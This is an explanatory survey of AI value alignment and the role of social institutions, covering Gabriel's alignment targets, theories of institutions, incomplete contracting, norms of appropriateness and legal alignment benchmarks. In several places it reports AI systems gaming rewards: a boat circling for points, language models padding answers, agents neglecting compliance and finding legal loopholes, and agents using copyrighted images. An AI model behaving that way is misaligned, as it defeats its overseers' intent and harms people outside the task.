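# Value Alignment and Social Institutions: Can Institutions Set the Standard for Technology?

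## The alignment problem and what an institution is

Value alignment is the task of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system behave in line with what people intend or value. It involves the technical problem of getting a system to follow any aim reliably and the normative problem of what aim it ought to follow and who gets to choose. Much of the field has pictured one person giving a task to one machine. Since about 2018, several writers have argued that this picture leaves out institutions, the lasting systems of rules and roles through which people do things together, such as law, medicine, markets and universities. These writers disagree about how institutions relate to alignment.

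The worry behind the alignment problem is older than the name. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) starts from checkers programs that reviewed past games and adjusted the weight they gave to each feature of a position. After ten to twenty hours of this, they could beat the people who had written them. Wiener, a mathematician at MIT and the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), concluded that a machine can arrive at strategies its designer did not foresee and carry them out before anyone has understood them. People control things by watching what happens and correcting it, so an off switch is of little use if the information comes too late.

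Wiener's examples were mostly fairy tales, but he also described a factory. The sorcerer's apprentice sets a broom to carry water and nearly drowns. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and is bankrupted by unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The broom and the factory both work as instructed. Wiener therefore warned that if people cannot step in once a machine has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

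He did not say who "we" are. In the bottle factory, "we" means the owner. In another of his examples, a machine learns from war games when to push the button in a real war. There "we" means a whole country, which might win by the games' scoring and still not survive. An owner can be wrong about his own wishes, as anyone can, but a country has no single mind to consult about what it wants.

### What designers might align a machine with

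Sixty years later, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) examined what "really desire" could mean. Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, listed six things that designers might align a system with and gave reasons for moving from each to the next. A smoker who tells a shopping agent to keep the house stocked can serve as an example.

An agent that follows *instructions* does literally what it is told, and might fill every room with tins. Gabriel's own examples are King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and a program that played the racing game CoastRunners. Its designers trained it to maximise its score, which it did by going round in circles without ever finishing the race. People can seldom write down everything they care about, so the system pursues a stand-in for what they want. Even a nearly correct stand-in can lead to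 disaster when a powerful system maximises it.

An agent that follows *expressed intentions* does what the person meant, so it buys the usual groceries. This takes a good deal of background knowledge. Gabriel notes that it includes some grasp of the culture and institutions that let people understand what others leave unsaid. But people can intend foolish or cruel things, and a fast machine will also have to act in situations about which nobody has formed an intention.

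Perhaps the agent should follow *revealed preferences*, the preferences a person's behaviour shows, since a machine can at least collect data on behaviour. The smoker buys cigarettes every week, so the agent orders them. Gabriel objects that many different sets of preferences would explain the same behaviour, which makes the inference unreliable, and that everyday behaviour is a poor guide to what people would prefer in an emergency. Gabriel also points out that addicts want what harms them, and that some people want to restrict other people's private lives or see them suffer. Finally, people who have never had much learn to hope for little, a point Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen, so a machine that served their preferences could help to keep them deprived.

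*Informed preferences* are what a person would want if they were rational and knew the facts. A smoker who had never heard of lung cancer might not want to smoke if they knew the risks, but one who already knows them and likes smoking anyway still would. Gabriel cites Hume for the general point that full information and good reasoning about means are compatible with any end, including harm to oneself or others. The agent can also no longer infer these preferences from behaviour alone, because somebody has to decide how to correct what it observes.

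An agent that serves a person's *interests*, or well-being, does what is best for them whatever they happen to want, so it would take away a smoker's cigarettes. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about well-being than about most moral questions, since nearly everyone counts health, security and education as part of it. But appealing to well-being doesn't settle claims between people. Theft might be in the smoker's interest, and punishing an innocent person might be in a society's interest if it prevented violence. It also leaves open whether future people and animals count.

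The remaining target is *values*, where the agent does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. In practice this means beliefs about value, because those are all that anyone could build into a machine. Values are an appealing target because they can make room for the other targets and also limit them. Mill's harm principle, for instance, lets people do as they like unless they harm someone else. But this again raises the question of whose values to use, and Gabriel responds by looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

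Not every system needs the later items on this list. For a program that sorts invoices, doing what the user meant is probably enough. Gabriel's objections apply most strongly to systems that act on their own and affect people other than the user.

Researchers often leave their alignment target unclear. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) collected 281 papers from 2022 to 2025 on the social side of alignment in language technology and had annotators label each paper's target. The most common label was "underspecified". The annotators read only titles and abstracts, so some of those papers may be clearer in the main text, but Dönmez and Falenska found much the same vagueness when they read part of the set more closely.

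### Why one person and one machine was too small a picture

Gabriel built his list mainly around one person and one agent. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) argued that this "one-to-one" picture misses much of what goes wrong when AI systems are used in a society. Their evidence came from systems already in use. Language software had picked up gender stereotypes about jobs that disadvantaged women. Tools that advised on parole, or on where to send police, had reproduced racial bias in the historical data. Face-analysis and healthcare software had worked poorly for women and for people who were not white. They call such failures "social value misalignment".

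The parole case shows the problem best. Suppose a parole board wants a quick way to sort prisoners by risk and gets one, but the tool is biased. It wrongs the prisoners, who gave it no instructions and whose preferences it never took into account. If the board intends to be fair, the tool fails the board too, but then the prisoners' protection depends on the board's good will. By the one-to-one standard, the tool would be perfectly aligned with a board that did not care about bias.

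Gabriel and Ghazavi also draw on older work on technology in general, which holds that tools change the options open to people who never chose those tools. Their best-known example comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner. According to Winner, Robert Moses's low bridges in New York limited public transport from poorer and mostly non-white neighbourhoods to richer public spaces.

Some researchers have proposed fixing this by combining everyone's preferences using voting theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, suggested in 2004 that AI should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together". Gabriel and Ghazavi think that such proposals may overlook the political part of the problem. They point to the Moral Machine experiment, which collected millions of people's judgements about whom a self-driving car should spare.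 The answers were noisy and differed between cultures, and people in poorer countries tended to give more weight to the lives of those with high status. A machine that faithfully added up such answers would reproduce a view that is widely held but hard to defend.

Gabriel and Ghazavi instead want "social value alignment", in which AI systems embody principles that the people affected widely endorse. Reasonable people disagree about morality, and argument alone is unlikely to persuade them all of one theory, so Gabriel and Ghazavi conclude that people have to work out such principles together. They call for this process more than they explain how to carry it out. Public and private bodies have published many ethical guidelines for AI, which tend to converge on words like transparency and fairness, but critics complain that a narrow group of experts wrote them.

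In a footnote, Gabriel and Ghazavi mention the philosopher Allen Buchanan's view that certain institutions and practices can lower the risk of a whole society going morally wrong, but they do not take it much further. Still, institutions are a natural place to look for help, because societies already use them to settle what people owe one another when they disagree. Courts and professions do this, with mixed results.

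### What an institution is

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions*, rival theories of institutions are often about different things. Three accounts are most relevant here.

The philosopher John Searle argued that institutions create new statuses. *Status functions and institutional facts* (Searle, 2015) compares a knife, which cuts because of its physical structure, with a twenty-dollar bill, which works as money only because people collectively accept it as money. The rules that create such statuses have the form "X counts as Y in context C"; for example, this piece of paper counts as money in the United States. These statuses carry rights and duties, which give people reasons to act whether or not they feel like it.

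Economists define institutions more plainly. In *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance*, North calls them "the rules of the game in a society", or more formally the constraints that people devise to shape their dealings with one another. *The Contribution of the New Institutional Economics*, a UNU-WIDER lecture that takes a similar approach, divides these constraints into formal rules, which policy can change overnight, and informal ones, which change very slowly.

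A rule on paper may have no effect, though. Guala and Hindriks (2020) illustrate this in *Institutions and Functions* with a joke that Italian drivers obey traffic lights in Milan, consider them in Rome and admire them in Naples. The formal rules are the same in all three cities, but whether drivers have reason to follow them depends on what other drivers do. They therefore define institutions as rules in equilibrium. In game theory, an equilibrium is a pattern of actions in which nobody can do better by changing only their own action.

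In the paper's example, two drivers, Ann and Bob, keep meeting at a crossroads. If Ann goes and Bob stops, she gets a payoff of 3 and he gets 2. If Bob goes and Ann stops, the payoffs swap. Either habit would be stable, but it would always favour the same driver. Tossing a coin each would be fair, but half the time they would both go or both stop. With a traffic light that shows green to each of them half the time, each driver averages (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5. Neither gains by disobeying the light, since going on red means driving into the other car and stopping on green means that both wait.

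Searle thinks this misses what makes something an institution. He was answering an earlier paper by the same pair. *Institutions, rules, and equilibria* (Hindriks and Guala 2015) had argued that status-creating rules are ordinary rules of conduct plus a new term, so that "money" names a pattern of behaviour such as taking these notes in payment. Searle replied that no set of commands about who may use a field amounts to a *right* to the field. He also argued that, although he might drive on the right only because everyone else does, his duty to keep a promise does not lapse when other people break theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to Searle's side. If people regularly trade with squirrel pelts, the pelts are already money, and it is hard to see what a further act of acceptance would add.

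The dispute matters to anyone who wants a machine to fit an institution. If Searle is right, the machine has to respect rights and duties, and it can't learn all of them by watching what people do. If Guala and Hindriks are right, a rule that everyone ignores is not part of the institution, however official it looks, and a self-driving car that knew only the written traffic code would be dangerous in the Naples of the joke. For most purposes, it is enough to define an institution as a lasting system of rules and roles that organises joint activity, which leaves the dispute open. Whether an institution must also have a purpose, such as health in the case of medicine, is a separate question.

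An organisation is a body with members and offices that works within institutions. Norms are narrower. Dönmez and Falenska describe them as expectations about proper conduct in a particular role or setting, which people maintain partly by sanctioning one another. They contrast norms with values such as equality, which apply across situations. So the university is an institution, the University of Groningen is an organisation, and the expectation that scholars disclose their sources is a norm. Usage varies, and Guala and Hindriks themselves call the University of Groningen an institution. The distinction is still useful because a system can serve the organisation while failing the institution. For example, a marking program might do everything one university's finance office asks and still be bad for teaching.

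The question is whether social institutions can set the standard for judging a technology, and which institutions would deserve that authority. Some writers treat institutions as the standard and consider an AI system aligned when it behaves as law, medicine or a similar practice requires. Others think institutions also need to be aligned, because a market or a state can drift away from what people value. Still others see institutions as the means of alignment, including the courts, regulators and rules that keep AI systems in check once they are in use.

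## The view that institutions supply the standard for AI

Nobody can write down in advance everything they want from a machine, or from another person. An employer can't tell a new worker everything that matters, yet most jobs get done without disaster because law, custom and professional habit fill in what the instructions leave out. Writers who treat institutions as the standard for AI think machines could draw on the same sources, so designers would not have to foresee everything.

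These sources also cover people who never instructed the machine. An anti-discrimination law, for example, can protect prisoners from a biased parole tool whether or not the parole board cares about bias.

### Why the worker walks around the vase

Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, work out this argument in detail in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They start from reinforcement learning, in which designers train a system with numerical rewards. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation.

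Economists call a similar arrangement the principal-agent problem. A principal delegates a task to an agent who has their own aims or information, and the principal has to find terms that make the agent do what the principal wants. The ideal solution would be a *complete contingent contract*, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world.

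In practice, people can't write such contracts. Even a simple deal to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what both sides would want if a hurricane destroyed the crop or the peas arrived rotten. People fail to think of every circumstance, and thinking of more of them takes time and money. Some facts matter to the parties, but no court could verify them. Sometimes the parties expect to learn more later, so they leave a point open to renegotiate or for a judge to decide.

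Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield pair most of these reasons with a reason that reward functions go wrong. Designers, too, fail to foresee situations and stop refining when more work seems too expensive. Engineers can't train a system on a value they don't know how to turn into a reward, just as a court can't enforce a term about something it can't verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore describe faulty rewards as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and better engineering would make the gaps smaller but not close them.

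They themselves raise a weak point in the comparison, which is that a worker has interests of her own, whereas a machine has only the goal its designer gives it. But that goal is the reward function as written, which can differ from what the designer meant. Where the two differ, the system will do well by the written reward and fail to do what the designer meant. The boat that circled for points without finishing the race did this without any cunning.

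Their main example, taken from an earlier paper on AI safety, is a robot that carries boxes. It learns to move them across an empty room and earns a reward for each box that arrives. Later, a vase of water stands in its path. The reward function gives no weight to vases, so the robot knocks the vase over. If the owner hired a woman to do the same job, under a contract that paid her per box and had no clause about vases, she would walk around the vase.

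She does this because the contract includes more than its written terms. Courts read *implied terms* into agreements, and custom adds others. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it or lose her job, other employers may hear about it, and she may feel ashamed. Both sides know this when they make the deal, so the owner can hire her without listing every fragile object in the building. She can also accept without worrying that she will owe him a finished job even if he locks her out, because she expects any neutral third party to reject such a claim.

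An engineer might try to fix the robot by adding a penalty for breaking vases, or for disturbing its surroundings in general. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that the right action depends heavily on the setting. If the boxes contain equipment that injured patients need at once, nobody cares about a vase. But if the vase is sacred, the patients themselves might believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. Loading a community's particular norms into the machine would therefore be as hopeless as writing the complete contract.

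They want a system that can work out, wherever it is, which actions the people there would treat as wrongful, and assign those actions a penalty. The written reward would still send the robot across the room with its boxes, but the predicted disapproval would add the penalty for breaking the vase that the written reward leaves out.

The robot would need to predict *judgement* and not just punishment, because if it only avoided penalties, it could break the vase whenever nobody was looking. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this idea to Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", the imagined observer through whose eyes people assess their own conduct. Children acquire something like this early. Very young children object when somebody breaks the arbitrary rules of a game they have just learned, and by about three they understand that a rule can apply in one setting and not in another.

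They also think that learning a community's norms is a different task from learning what individuals prefer. Norms are durable patterns in how a group behaves, so a system could know what each person likes and still not know what the group would condemn. This account of norms is close to Guala and Hindriks's account of institutions, so it is open to Searle's objection about rights. It also will not satisfy anyone who thinks institutions are more than patterns among individuals.

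The proposal is a conjecture about what any robust solution will need, and the paper doesn't describe a working system. The proposal also leaves open which community's norms a machine should follow. In the sacred vase example, the robot's owner and the patients could easily belong to different communities. A machine that can learn any community's norms can also learn bad ones.

### Paying for the part that can be measured

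A small example shows how badly things can go when designers try to avoid these problems through better measurement, rewarding whatever they can measure as strongly as possible and leaving the rest to take care of itself.

A mechanic has 10 units of effort to divide between repairing cars and diagnosing them honestly. Her employer can count only the repair work. Suppose the value of her work is the two amounts multiplied together. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25, the highest possible value, while a 7/3 split gives 21 and a 9/1 split gives 9. If the employer pays a bonus for each unit of repair work, she earns most by putting all 10 units into repairs, which maximizes the amount he counts but reduces the value of her work to 10 × 0 = 0. On a fixed salary, she would gain nothing from neglecting diagnosis and might as well do the job properly.

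This is a simplified version of a model that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991. In their model, the worker chooses both how much effort to make and how to divide it among tasks. She dislikes both effort and risk, and the employer sees only noisy measures of what she did. The value of the work can also depend on the tasks in many ways. Multiplication is an extreme choice, because neglecting one task makes all the work worthless. In the mechanic's case, even a tiny bonus leads her to put all her effort into repairs, whereas in the full model the shift depends on the size of the bonus and on how much the tasks compete for her effort.

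The lesson holds despite these complications. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain it, the right reward for a measurable task depends on how it affects tasks that nobody can measure, and sometimes it is best to offer no reward. Holmström and Milgrom's own example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. She has a reason to drill pupils for the test and neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. The mechanic example comes from other economists, who described a repair shop that paid staff for completed repairs and so encouraged them to mislead customers about what their cars needed.

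Many jobs for AI also combine several tasks that look like one. Fetching coffee, for example, includes not hurting anyone in the break room. Designers of a self-driving car can reward it for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but they can't easily reward it for making room for other drivers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers may have to reward quick arrival less than they could, so that a weak and unreliable signal for considerate driving still has some effect.

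*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) makes the same complaint about current AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Developers usually score agents on whether they finish the task. Because that score leaves out compliance and security, agents learn to neglect them, according to the paper.

The fixed salary, however, has no simple equivalent for a machine. It works for teachers because most of them would do some teaching anyway, out of habit and conscience. A system that gets the same reward whatever it does learns nothing from that reward. Weakening the reward for the measured task therefore helps only if something else supplies the missing incentive, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield look to the norms of the surrounding community for this.

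### Social, economic and contractual frameworks

*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) applied the contract argument to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. In this version, the developer or user is the principal and the model is the agent. The contract consists of an action and the reward for it.

For an LLM, the reward usually comes from people's choices between pairs of answers. From these choices, developers train a second model that gives each answer a score *r*. The scores are meant to predict what people would choose. The chance that they prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

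e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂).

If two answers score 2 and 1, people should prefer the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time. Developers then train the LLM to produce answers that score well. This contract is incomplete because people compared only a limited number of answers, and the score may reward the wrong feature. For example, an LLM can learn to pad its answers because longer ones tend to score higher, even when the extra length doesn't help anyone.

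Stańczak and colleagues draw on three areas. The *social* framework is about norms. An LLM that suggests going to a bar in a place where alcohol is forbidden fails to account for a norm that any resident would know. Norms also change. Remote work once seemed unprofessional but is now ordinary in many industries, so a model trained mostly on older text may repeat the outdated judgement.

The *economic* framework is about combining the interests of many people. One benchmark is Pareto efficiency, where nobody can become better off without making somebody else worse off. This is a weak test of fairness, since, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had already pointed out, a perfect market passes it while giving little weight to anyone who starts with little. Both papers also accept the economists' result that no coherent measure of social welfare can rest on individual preferences alone. People therefore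 have to decide together, through politics, which values come first.

The *contractual* framework covers written rules and the procedures for applying them. Some of these, such as the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, stay outside the model, while others shape its training. In constitutional AI, an LLM criticises and rewrites its own answers using a written list of principles. In another method, called debate, models argue for competing answers and a human judge picks the better-supported one, much as in a courtroom.

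These proposals use institutions in two ways. The norm about alcohol determines what an LLM should recommend, so the institution is the standard. Debate uses only the procedure of a court, and developers could use it to enforce any principles, including ones that no court would recognise.

The paper also presents an argument against its own main idea. Stańczak and colleagues write that the contract metaphor makes alignment look like a deal with some clauses missing. In schools, hospitals and courts, people are still working out what their practices ought to value, and they often disagree. On this view, the vagueness of an LLM's objectives is an opportunity for those people to shape them. This is a good objection to relying on implied terms, which work best where a community's members already agree. Nearly everyone thinks a robot should avoid breaking a vase, but teachers differ on when a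 tutoring program should give a struggling pupil the answer.

### Appropriateness

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, think alignment is the wrong idea to start from. To them, the word suggests that a society has some shared goal beneath its disagreements, which everyone would endorse once they had cleared up their misunderstandings. They think people in a working society go on disagreeing but manage to live together because they have ways of preventing and settling conflicts, including a shared sense of what is appropriate. Trying to align everybody could easily mean that one group imposes its values on the others.

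In their theory, a *convention* is a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of the weight of precedent. A *sanction* is anything said or done that conveys approval or disapproval, from a raised eyebrow to a fine. A *norm* exists when strangers widely share a convention of sanctioning some behaviour. Laws are norms that people can state as rules. Other norms, such as how close to stand in conversation, have no agreed wording, but people still notice when somebody breaks them. Among friends, by contrast, who should pay for dinner depends on who paid last time.

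Appropriateness in this sense varies with the setting and is often arbitrary, so an AI system has no single standard of good conduct to meet. A writing assistant for a fantasy game needs to be able to describe some violence that would be out of place in a kindergarten. Leibo and colleagues compare a chatbot, which has to moderate its own output, to the moderator of an online forum, who works partly from written rules and partly from a feel for what the community accepts.

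They also argue that the technical problem has become easier since Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote. Researchers used to worry about how to tell a cleaning robot that it may throw away a sweet wrapper but should set aside a phone. An LLM trained on human writing already contains this common sense, so the robot's owner could tell it to behave as a human janitor would. Leibo and colleagues say that failures now look more like an actor forgetting which part to play, for example when a user tricks a chatbot into dropping its safeguards.

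They are right that the robot no longer has to discover from scratch that people object to broken vases. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also wanted the predicted objection to affect what the robot does, and a system can have the relevant knowledge without using it. An appropriate act also need not be a good one, since the same social pressures can keep bad behaviour in place, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge.

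### Robots in institutional roles

The philosopher Seumas Miller uses a different standard. In his general theory, certain collective goods define an institution, as health might define medicine. In *Robots, Institutional Roles and Collective Ends*, Miller (2023) argues that robots in institutional settings should be instruments that serve those goods under tight human control.

His first reason is that robots are not rational agents, so they cannot choose ultimate ends, including those of an institution. His second is that they are not moral agents, so they cannot make the discretionary moral judgements that an institutional role requires. A robot can therefore have only a limited role in an *organisation*, doing specialised tasks that need no moral judgement. It might sort blood samples in a hospital, but it could not be a doctor in the full sense.

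Suppose a hospital uses a program to decide which patients a specialist sees first. Judged by what the community would condemn, the program passes as long as people would not object to its choices. If the standard is instead the good that defines medicine, the program fails when patients' health gets worse, even if everyone is content with the program. Miller's approach would also let a doctor decide when a patient's circumstances justify an exception.

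But it is hard to keep a job free of moral judgement. Even carrying boxes can require it, as the vase example shows, and a supervisor can't approve every step of a machine meant to reduce supervision. If Miller is right about what they lack, employers should give robots much narrower jobs than many AI agents now have.

### Law as the best-developed case

Custom is mostly unwritten and people dispute what an institution is for, but law has a public text and officials who interpret it. In *Law Informs Code*, Nay (2022) argued that designers should align AI with democratically endorsed law. Developers have little connection with the billions of people their systems may affect, and plans to build "ethics" into AI leave it unclear whose ethics to use. Nay thinks law has an authoritative way of combining many people's views into one answer, which surveys and developers' own beliefs lack. He grants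 that law partly reflects who has held power, but claims that it is still the most legitimate source available.

Nay was also interested in law as a way of communicating. A rule, such as a speed limit, gives a definite answer, while a legal *standard*, such as a duty to take reasonable care, conveys an aim that people can apply to situations nobody foresaw. One standard that suits AI agents is *fiduciary duty*, such as the loyalty a trustee owes to the people whose money she manages.

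*Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) tested whether LLMs understood this duty, using thousands of questions built from US court opinions. OpenAI's newest model at the time answered 78% correctly, and the one before it 73%. A model from 2020 scored 27%, worse than guessing. These models are now old, and answering questions about loyalty is easier than being loyal when it requires a sacrifice.

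Cullen O'Keefe, a legal scholar, uses the term *law-following AI* for a system that, in his definition as quoted by Nay, complies rigorously with a defined set of human rules and uses legal techniques to interpret them. O'Keefe, Gabriel and Gillian Hadfield are among the seventeen people who wrote the fullest survey of the field, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026). The survey supports both regulation, which puts duties on the companies and people who make or use AI, and *legal alignment*, which means designing the system itself to act in accordance with law.

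The most direct way for institutions to supply the standard for AI is to use the *content* of the law as the target. An agent that builds a website would respect copyright just as a human designer should, even though the agent has no legal duties. Kolt and colleagues note that recent laws on advanced AI in California and New York already refer to conduct by a model that would be a crime if a human did it. O'Keefe and others have explored a more ambitious option, which is to change the law to put duties on AI systems directly. This might require treating them as legal actors, somewhat as the law treats corporations.

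Designers could also borrow the *methods* that lawyers use to interpret rules. Suppose a developer has told an AI system to "respect privacy", and a user asks it to work out from public information who runs an anonymous account. The wording alone doesn't settle whether the system should help. A lawyer would ask what the instruction was for and how people had resolved similar cases, and the system could do the same.

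Or they could copy legal *structures*. The law of agency deals with people who act for others, such as employees. It limits what they may do, sets out when they may delegate a task, and sometimes requires them to consult the person they act for. An AI assistant that spends its user's money raises the same questions about limits, delegation and consultation.

Kolt and colleagues think that law has several advantages over the documents companies write to describe how their models should behave. In a democracy, people can watch law being made and take part in making it. Courts test it against real disputes, so it contains far more detail than a company's list of principles. It has different rules for different roles, and it often requires officials to give reasons for their decisions. There are also accepted ways to change it. When a legislature amends a statute, the target for legally aligned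 AI changes too, although engineers still have to get the new rule into the system.

Law also helps with the question of which community counts, because legal systems have rules about jurisdiction. But the places where the system runs, where its developer or user is, and where it affects people could all be relevant. Kolt and colleagues leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose among them. Until someone settles this, a company that builds a "legally aligned" system still has to make important choices about which law the system follows.

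### What the companies' own rules say about law

Two leading AI companies publish long documents about how their models should behave. According to Kolt and colleagues, OpenAI's *Model Spec* requires its models to comply with applicable laws. It also ranks instructions in a "chain of command", although it remains hard to decide which rule or value should take priority when they conflict.

Anthropic calls its document a constitution. The original 2023 version included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and on Apple's terms of service. These two texts have very different claims to authority, since states adopted one at the United Nations and a company wrote the other for its customers. Kolt and colleagues report that the 2026 revision no longer incorporates legal texts in this way, though they still list it among the documents that incorporate legal principles. They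 also say the revision tries to give better guidance on conflicts between values, which the original largely lacked.

Their main criticism is that the companies write these documents themselves, with little public input and often without explaining why they chose one principle over another. Even a rule that a model must obey the law is then a company's rule, which the company can reword or drop. Kolt and colleagues also judge that current AI systems are generally not designed to comply with the law, whatever the documents require.

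### How well AI agents follow the law

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested whether AI agents respect copyright while doing ordinary commercial work. The agents had to choose a main picture for a web page, a design for merchandise such as T-shirts, or images for a pitch to investors. Of the 200 photographs available, half came from the US National Park Service and were free to use, and half came from a commercial picture library and were protected. Each protected photograph had a free counterpart of similar subject and quality, and none had a visible watermark. An agent could therefore do every job lawfully, but to tell the two kinds apart reliably, it had to take the extra step of opening the information attached to each picture and reading the copyright notice.

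They ran eleven models, released between May 2024 and December 2025, 240 times on each combination of job and wording. They also gave equivalent jobs to 176 people without legal training. The table shows how often each chose a protected picture, averaged over the three jobs.

| | Plain request | Told to respect copyright | Told not to worry about licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36% | 2% | 48% |
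| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38% | 11% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 13% | 26% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 50% | 25% | 66% |

Since half of the pictures were protected, an agent choosing at random would be wrong 50% of the time. After a plain request, Llama-4-Scout did no better than chance, and the others did only somewhat better. A reminder about copyright at least halved the error rate for every model, so the agents were able to check but didn't do so reliably unless reminded.

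In the last column, where the user dismissed licences, people broke the rule more often than after a plain request. So did all four open-weight models, such as Llama-4-Scout, whose parameters anyone can download. But all seven proprietary models chose protected pictures less often. Hui and colleagues suggest that any mention of licences, even a dismissive one, may prompt these models to comply. If so, the dismissive request worked partly as a reminder, and the result doesn't show that the models were defending the law.

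Hui and colleagues also read 100 runs in which an agent had chosen a protected picture. In about 45 of them, the agent never opened the copyright information. In about 25, it opened it but chose the picture anyway. Some of these agents lost track of which pictures they had checked, and others assumed that the user must have cleared everything in the project folder. The agent recognised the problem and put the user's wishes first in only about 10 runs, so most of the failures had little to do with choosing a customer over the law.

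The human results are awkward for anyone who wants machines to learn norms from ordinary behaviour. More than a third of the people used a protected picture when nobody mentioned copyright, so a system that copied them would learn to skip the copyright check. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would reply that the robot should learn what people condemn, which can differ from what they do. That is a fair reply, but behaviour is much easier to observe than condemnation. The human figures are also rough, because they seem to come from about fifteen people for each combination of job and wording.

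*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on a wider range of law, including data protection, discrimination and consumer protection. Lichkovski and colleagues wrote 60 innocent-looking requests, expanded them to 600 variants, and compared each agent's first actions with a list of what EU law allows. Among seven models, the share of lawful runs ranged from 38% for Qwen3 14B to 55% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Larger models were not reliably better. The smallest of three Qwen models (8 billion parameters) scored 53%, and the largest (32 billion) scored 45%.

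The researchers then put the text of the relevant laws into Gemini 2.5 Flash's instructions and told it to comply. This made almost no difference, whereas a one-line reminder had worked well in the copyright test. Perhaps the reminder worked because it pointed to a single easy check, while the model still had to apply the EU laws to the case at hand, but the two tests differ in too many ways to be sure. The EU results are also shaky because Lichkovski and colleagues left out runs in which the model never used the necessary tool, which removed about 70% of runs in the worst category.

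Newer models have since replaced those used in both tests, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the systems now on sale. But the tests do show that an AI agent can be given the relevant law and still not follow it.

### What law leaves out

Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound" for safe and ethical AI, because law covers only a small part of what a community values. A chatbot that flatters a lonely user into talking to it all day may well break no law. In such cases, the standard has to come from elsewhere, such as the less formal norms that Leibo and colleagues describe or the goods that Miller thinks institutions exist to provide.

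In other cases, the law is too strict. Legislators write many laws on the assumption that people will sometimes break them and that the police will sometimes choose not to enforce them. Most people may sympathize with a driver who speeds to get someone to hospital. A self-driving car that could never speed would follow the limit more strictly than the public or lawmakers intended. Kolt and colleagues also doubt that AI should obey every law, since some laws are unjust.

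Some legal concepts are hard to apply to machines. Many crimes depend on what a person intended, and it is unclear what would count as intention in an AI system. Lawmakers also wrote laws with human beings in mind, and an action that is harmless when a few people take it might do great harm when millions of AI agents take it at high speed.

A system could also follow the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. If developers train models to score well on compliance tests, the models may become good at finding loopholes. This is the mechanic's problem again, with lawfulness as the measured task. Kolt and colleagues therefore want systems to use legal reasoning about what a rule is for, though they admit that current models are not yet reliable enough at it. They add that human lawyers routinely exploit loopholes for their clients.

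Kolt and colleagues also note that AI systems are starting to help draft legislation, interpret legal texts and write judicial opinions. If this continues, the systems that are supposed to follow the law will increasingly shape what it says, which is a fundamental problem for using law as an outside standard. They suggest limiting AI's part in lawmaking and leaving the important decisions to people.

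## The view that institutions must themselves be aligned

Suppose a lending company tells its AI system to find the borrowers who will pay the most in late fees, and the system finds them. The system has followed its instructions and the company's policies, and if this kind of lending is legal, it has followed the law too. Anyone who thinks the borrowers still have a complaint has to find fault with the company, or with the market and laws that make such lending profitable. Several writers conclude from cases like this that people need to align institutions as well as the AI systems inside them.

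### Aligned with the operator or with everyone

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) describe the problem in economic terms. An AI system has *direct alignment* when its goals are consistent with those of its operator, the person or organisation that controls it. It has *social alignment* when its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. A system can have direct alignment without social alignment because of *externalities*, which are effects on people who never agreed to them and receive no compensation.

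In their main example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network. The system also makes its users more politically polarised. If this dismays Mark, the failure is one of direct alignment, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on, the system is doing what he wants and the failure is social. Better engineering would help only in the first case, but nobody could tell which case it was by examining the system alone, because the software and the harm are identical in both.

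The two standards can lead to different choices, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose Mark can choose how strongly the system favours provocative posts. Suppose also that the company's profit captures all the benefits and that someone can put a price on the harm to everyone else.

| Setting | Profit | Harm to others | Profit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Medium | 10 | 2 | 8 |
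| Strong | 12 | 7 | 5 |

A system aligned with a profit-seeking company would use the strong setting, which earns 12. The medium setting is best for society. The weak one does no harm but gives up too much. This fits Korinek and Balwit's view that social alignment means weighing externalities properly and only sometimes eliminating them. If a government taxed the company an amount equal to the harm, the company would keep only the amount in the last column, and Mark would choose the medium setting even if he cared about nobody else.

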